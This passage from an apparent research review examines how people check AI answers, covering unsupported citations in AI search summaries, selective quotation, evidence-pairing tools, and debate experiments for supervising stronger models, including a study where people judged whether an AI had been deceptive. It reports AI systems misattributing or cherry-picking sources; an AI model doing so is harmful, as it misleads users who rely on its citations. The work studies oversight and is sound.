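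Such detectors make mistakes, and a page written with AI may be accurate. But a user who checks one AI's answer against another AI's unverified text learns little, because the second system may have made the same mistake, or both may have picked up the same error elsewhere.

An AI may also cite a genuine source that had nothing to do with its answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to research that distinguishes the pages a system appears to visit from those it cites, and cautions against treating citations as a full record of what it retrieved. Citations are therefore a poor guide to how the AI reached its answer, but a reliable page that confirms a claim is still good evidence for it.

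Some AI answers cite no sources for users to open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 Overviews (9.4%) cited nothing. The rest cited 8.5 sources on average. Overviews were less likely to cite sources when questions were longer, more complex or riskier, so users were more likely to have nothing to check when an error could do more harm.

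### Whether the source supports the claim

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, found that AI search engines often made unsupported statements and cited sources inaccurately. The problem persists in Google's AI summaries, which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split into 98,020 claims for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). The cited pages did not support 11.0% of those claims.

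The 11% is the share of claims that a user could not confirm by opening the cited pages. It differs from the summaries' error rate because a claim can be true but missing from the cited page, or false even though the page supports it.

The sites that Google's summaries cited were more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same screen. However, Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the claim. A user who sees a government address but doesn't open the link therefore learns almost nothing about whether the claim appears there.

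In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that systems that retrieve documents before answering can still fabricate supporting evidence in scientific tasks. They also warn that research tools may omit important findings, an error users can't detect by checking only what the answer contains.

### Genuine quotations that mislead

An answer can quote its sources accurately and still give a false impression by leaving others out. If two of ten trials found that a drug works, a system could quote those two and omit the other eight. A user who opened both links would find the quotations in the sources.

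The same thing can happen within a sentence. A system defending the false claim about tea bags in Warren and colleagues' experiment could quote "all tea bags" word for word from the document that says "not all tea bags".

Selection also changes how strongly a quotation supports an answer. As a made-up example, suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and 60% of pages on a subject contain a sentence supporting its answer when the answer is right, compared with 20% when it is wrong. If a user opens one page at random and finds a supporting sentence, the odds that the answer is right triple (60% ÷ 20% = 3), and the probability rises from 70% to about 88%.

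Now suppose that the system searches eight pages and shows only a supporting sentence, if it finds one. If the pages are independent, the chance of finding at least one such sentence for a wrong answer is:

1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%

If the answer is right, the chance of finding a supporting sentence is almost 100%. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds that the AI is right by only about 1.2, which raises the probability from 70% to 74%. The sentence may be identical in both cases, but in the second the user doesn't know what was on the other seven pages. If six of them contradicted the answer, knowing that would be far more useful than seeing the quotation.

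### Checking quotations and linking to the passage

A program can check quotations word for word against the source, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system did. This takes little compute and doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it would pass "all tea bags", because it doesn't test whether the neighbouring words reverse the meaning. Jain and colleagues did not compare checked quotations with unchecked ones, so their experiment doesn't show how much the check helped.

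Linking to the exact passage saves users from searching a long page. The *PageGuide* browser extension, which shows evidence where it appears on the page, raised users' accuracy in verifying answers by 12 percentage points. Readers can also see the surrounding text, which gives them a better chance of noticing a missing "not", but the link doesn't show them what other pages say.

### Pairing each claim with its evidence

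PaperTrail, the system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues built for questions about research papers, also tries to show what an answer leaves out. A language model first splits each paper into claims, and a program finds the sentences in the paper that seem to support each one. The system then splits the AI's answer to a user's question into claims and matches them with the relevant claims from the papers.

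The screen separately lists the papers' claims that the answer includes and those it omits, with the supporting text for each. It also marks claims in the answer that seem to lack support. A bar shows what share of the relevant claims the answer covers. If the answer's selection is one-sided, the list of omissions should be long.

That list depends on the model that compiles it. In tests on two collections of scientific text, the model found 62% of the reference claims in one and 88% in the other. Some of the misses may be due to flaws in the reference lists, one of which was generated by another AI. Still, a user who finds no important omissions can't be sure that there are none.

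Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, using four papers about Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers and the other defended one of them against criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler version for the other, which linked sentences in the AI's answers to the exact source text. The study therefore compares PaperTrail with links to exact passages, not with answers that have no sources.

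| | Links to exact source text | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the AI significantly less with PaperTrail, and usability was also significantly lower. Their reliance on the AI and their confidence did not differ significantly, and they changed its text no more than they did without PaperTrail.

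The reliance score says little about whether they caught errors. The researchers calculated it, after removing common words, as:

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes ÷ number of words in the longer version)

Someone who corrected the one wrong figure in a draft with 150 remaining words would score 0.993, almost the same as someone who changed nothing. Rewriting half the draft for style would give a score of about 0.5, even if no errors were corrected. PaperTrail could have helped people find a few serious errors, or none, without a visible effect on this score.

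Participants also had little time. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One said it had led them to rely on the AI more and check less than they otherwise would have, and another admitted reading none of the papers.

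## Arguments for and against an answer

Systems such as PaperTrail list what an answer left out, but users still have to work out whether any of it counts against the answer. Other systems present the opposing case directly. They show evidence for and against every option, have two models argue before a human judge, or offer several candidate answers with a reason for each. Designers usually hide which answer the system favours, so users have to weigh the options themselves.

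### Evidence on every option, without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The user picks an option, asks for the evidence for and against it, and moves on to another. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for skin cancer. A doctor who suspects melanoma can see which features of the image support or count against that diagnosis, then check other diagnoses the same way.

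Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate this evidence with a formula called weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a feature *x*:

weight of evidence = log (chance of *x* if *h* is true ÷ chance of *x* if *h* is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of cheap houses are old, compared with 20% of other houses. Being old then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a low price. If 10% of cheap houses have a fireplace, compared with 40% of others, having a fireplace has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. For an old house with a fireplace, the two weights add up to about −0.3, which counts slightly against a low price.

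Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features, including age, location and quality of construction. The model was wrong about half of the houses. When people did not see the model's answer, the researchers counted them as rejecting it if they chose a different price.

| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Minutes for the whole task |
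|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer, with the evidence on it | 26% | 82% | 17.9 |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 46% | 59% | 18.6 |
| Evidence on all three prices, no answer | 47% | 76% | 18.1 |

Hiding the answer made people disagree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding evidence on the other two prices brought back most of the agreement with right answers but none of the agreement with wrong ones. People who saw evidence on all three prices were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more sceptical. They agreed with right answers 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw the AI's answer.

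People's judgments were still poor. Le and colleagues scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. People scored 0.27 with evidence on all three prices and 0.29 with the AI's answer, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving their chosen price a 50% chance.

The evidence also came from the model's own statistics, and participants had nothing to check it against. It was closer to feature highlighting than to a source passage. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high price, but the actual price was high. In a follow-up where 95 people explained their choices, everyone who saw evidence on all three prices got this house wrong.

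*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the chance that each individual earned more than the median. Participants could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
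| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group used evaluative AI as Miller describes it, choosing what to look at. It had the worst average score, though the differences in accuracy were not significant. Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence every time. When explaining their decisions, people in this group mentioned 1.6 of the facts on average, compared with 3.1 for those without AI. The evidence may therefore have replaced people's own analysis.

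The number of options may explain why the two experiments disagree. With only two options, evidence against "above the median" is equally evidence for "below the median", so splitting the evidence into two columns adds no information to an ordinary chart of feature weights. With three house prices, each option had its own evidence, and people could see when two prices were almost equally likely.

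In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied how much evidence people need before they say yes. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, sometimes with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while people who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds.

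The researchers measured people's threshold for saying yes as:

*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate))

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and a higher *c* means more caution. Someone who spots 50% of real themes and wrongly accepts 10% of absent ones has a *c* of 0.64. Someone who spots 60% and wrongly accepts 15% is about as good as the first person at telling real themes from absent ones, but is less cautious, with a *c* of 0.39.

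Recommendations lowered people's threshold for saying a theme was present, compared with having no AI, even when people could also explore alternatives. Evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but people without AI were very cautious, so it may have been an improvement, depending on how often themes were present and which mistake mattered more. The result does not show that recommendations made people miss more of the AI's errors.

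### Two debaters and a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Researchers assign each of two debaters one of two possible answers.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. They read each other's arguments and reply, often for two more rounds. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
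4. The judge picks an answer.

Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one of the two answers and is right half the time. Consultancy resembles an AI answer with a one-sided written rationale.

In an early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with a passage, along with opposing arguments by human writers and extracts from the text. The arguments didn't help the judges answer questions about the passage, and a follow-up with a second round of argument had the same result.

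In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories of around 28,000 characters that they could not read. They saw only the arguments and short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. The 19 participants, most of them experienced student debaters, took turns debating and judging. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancy sessions. When GPT-4 wrote the arguments, judges did equally well with both methods.

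The result changed with a stronger model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Most of the improvement over 60% therefore came with a single adviser, even though that adviser was wrong half the time, and adding an opponent raised accuracy by another ten points.

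### How much depends on verified quotations

In Khan and colleagues' system, a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations, but they couldn't look up the surrounding text. The opposing debater could read that text and quote any nearby words that changed the meaning, a check that is missing when there is only a single adviser.

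The judges' mistakes show how much the evidence mattered. In 74% of consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In 67% of debate mistakes, the debater with the right answer chose quotations badly. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, but only with AI judges. These judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy because the arguments made the wrong side more persuasive. Nobody has reported the same comparison with human judges, but the AI judges' results fit Jain and colleagues' finding that people were worse at judging an AI's errors when they saw its reasoning and verdict than when they saw only source passages.

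Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without such evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

### Debates about the real world

People judging real claims already have some knowledge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after a debate or a consultancy, in which GPT-4o cited sources the researchers supplied. The consultancy rows combine figures from the paper's breakdown.

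| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy, adviser right | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, adviser wrong | 61% | 37% |

A wrong adviser talked many people out of correct answers, and this happened much less often in debates. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, final accuracy was not significantly higher with debate than with consultancy.

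In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text or a quotation checker. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

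This suggests that debate can help without verified quotations, but the evidence is weaker than the 16-point rise makes it seem. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its members could have improved just by guessing again. The percentages imply that the groups had about 90 and 80 judges, so the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be chance. Accuracy also rose in two other groups that read debates before discussing them, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. The final accuracies are also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues' judges reached, though the questions were too different for a direct comparison.

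### Several candidate answers

Showing people a few possible answers gives them less to read than a debate does. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet produce its three most likely answers to a question, each with a short rationale. People saw the answers in random order, without the model's confidence, so that they would not simply pick the one it rated most likely.

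The full study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included answering factual questions, deciding whether an AI had been deceptive and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the study used their most common answer. The percentages for items that Sonnet got right can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | No help | Three candidates with rationales |
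|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Accuracy when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the screen was right, people who picked a candidate rarely chose the right one. They did so only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies someone had preferred. Picking at random would have done better, so the wrong candidates must have looked more convincing.

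Another form of help had a similar effect. A different model, Gemini, split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The problem may therefore be seeing a model's answers at all, rather than the three-candidate format.

These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also tiny, with only 11 people judging the 640 agent plans without help. On the unsafe plans, accuracy was 89.7% without help and 81.2% with candidates, but a few unusually good or bad judges could account for much of the difference.

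The assistant also couldn't search the web, but the version of Sonnet used to define "right" and "wrong" in the table could do so on two of the eight sets of tasks. The candidates on the screen could therefore be worse than the answers in the comparison. The lack of search probably contributed to the 26-point fall in accuracy on one set of factual questions. It can't explain the fall on deception questions, where neither version searched the web.

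### What the successful formats had in common

Two-sided formats worked best when the opposing side had relevant information that the user lacked. Khan and colleagues' debaters had the whole story, and each could quote whatever the other left out. In Shi and colleagues' study, one model wrote all three rationales, usually from material that people could already see. If the model misunderstood the question, its case for the right answer could be weak. The misleading house-price evidence was a similar failure, because the model that made the mistake also supplied the evidence against the right answer.

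Opposing arguments written by a single AI had no clear overall advantage in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment or Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. In Si and colleagues' study, people who read ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim relied on ChatGPT less, but did no better than people who read retrieved passages.

Extracts from the text are not enough on their own, since Parrish and colleagues' judges had them too and the extracts did not help them. Those judges could skim the passage themselves, so the extracts may have told them little new. Their debates were also shorter, and either difference could explain the result.

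Debate experiments also guarantee that one of the two answers is right. In practice, both may be wrong, and an easy win over a bad alternative could make a wrong answer look well tested.

### Underreliance and time

Arguments against a right answer can persuade people to reject it. In Le and colleagues' experiment, underreliance rose from 18% when people were shown the AI's answer to 24% when they were shown evidence on all three prices. If the AI had been right more than about 76% of the time, the loss on its right answers would have outweighed even the largest possible gain on its wrong ones.

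Debate is usually compared with an adviser who is wrong half the time, and the same calculation shows that it compares less favourably with a more accurate one. At the accuracies in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people would be right 79% of the time with a single adviser who was right 90% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. Debate gives higher overall accuracy only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. People would still make fewer errors with debate in the cases where the adviser was wrong.

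Evidence on each option added no time in Le and colleagues' study, but it added 10 to 15 seconds per estimate in Kornowicz's and about 20 seconds per decision in Benk and Miller's. Debates take much longer. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes per claim, whether people had one adviser or two debaters.

An organisation could save time by arranging debates only for doubtful answers, but it would need to know which answers those are. Shi and colleagues used confidence scores to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.
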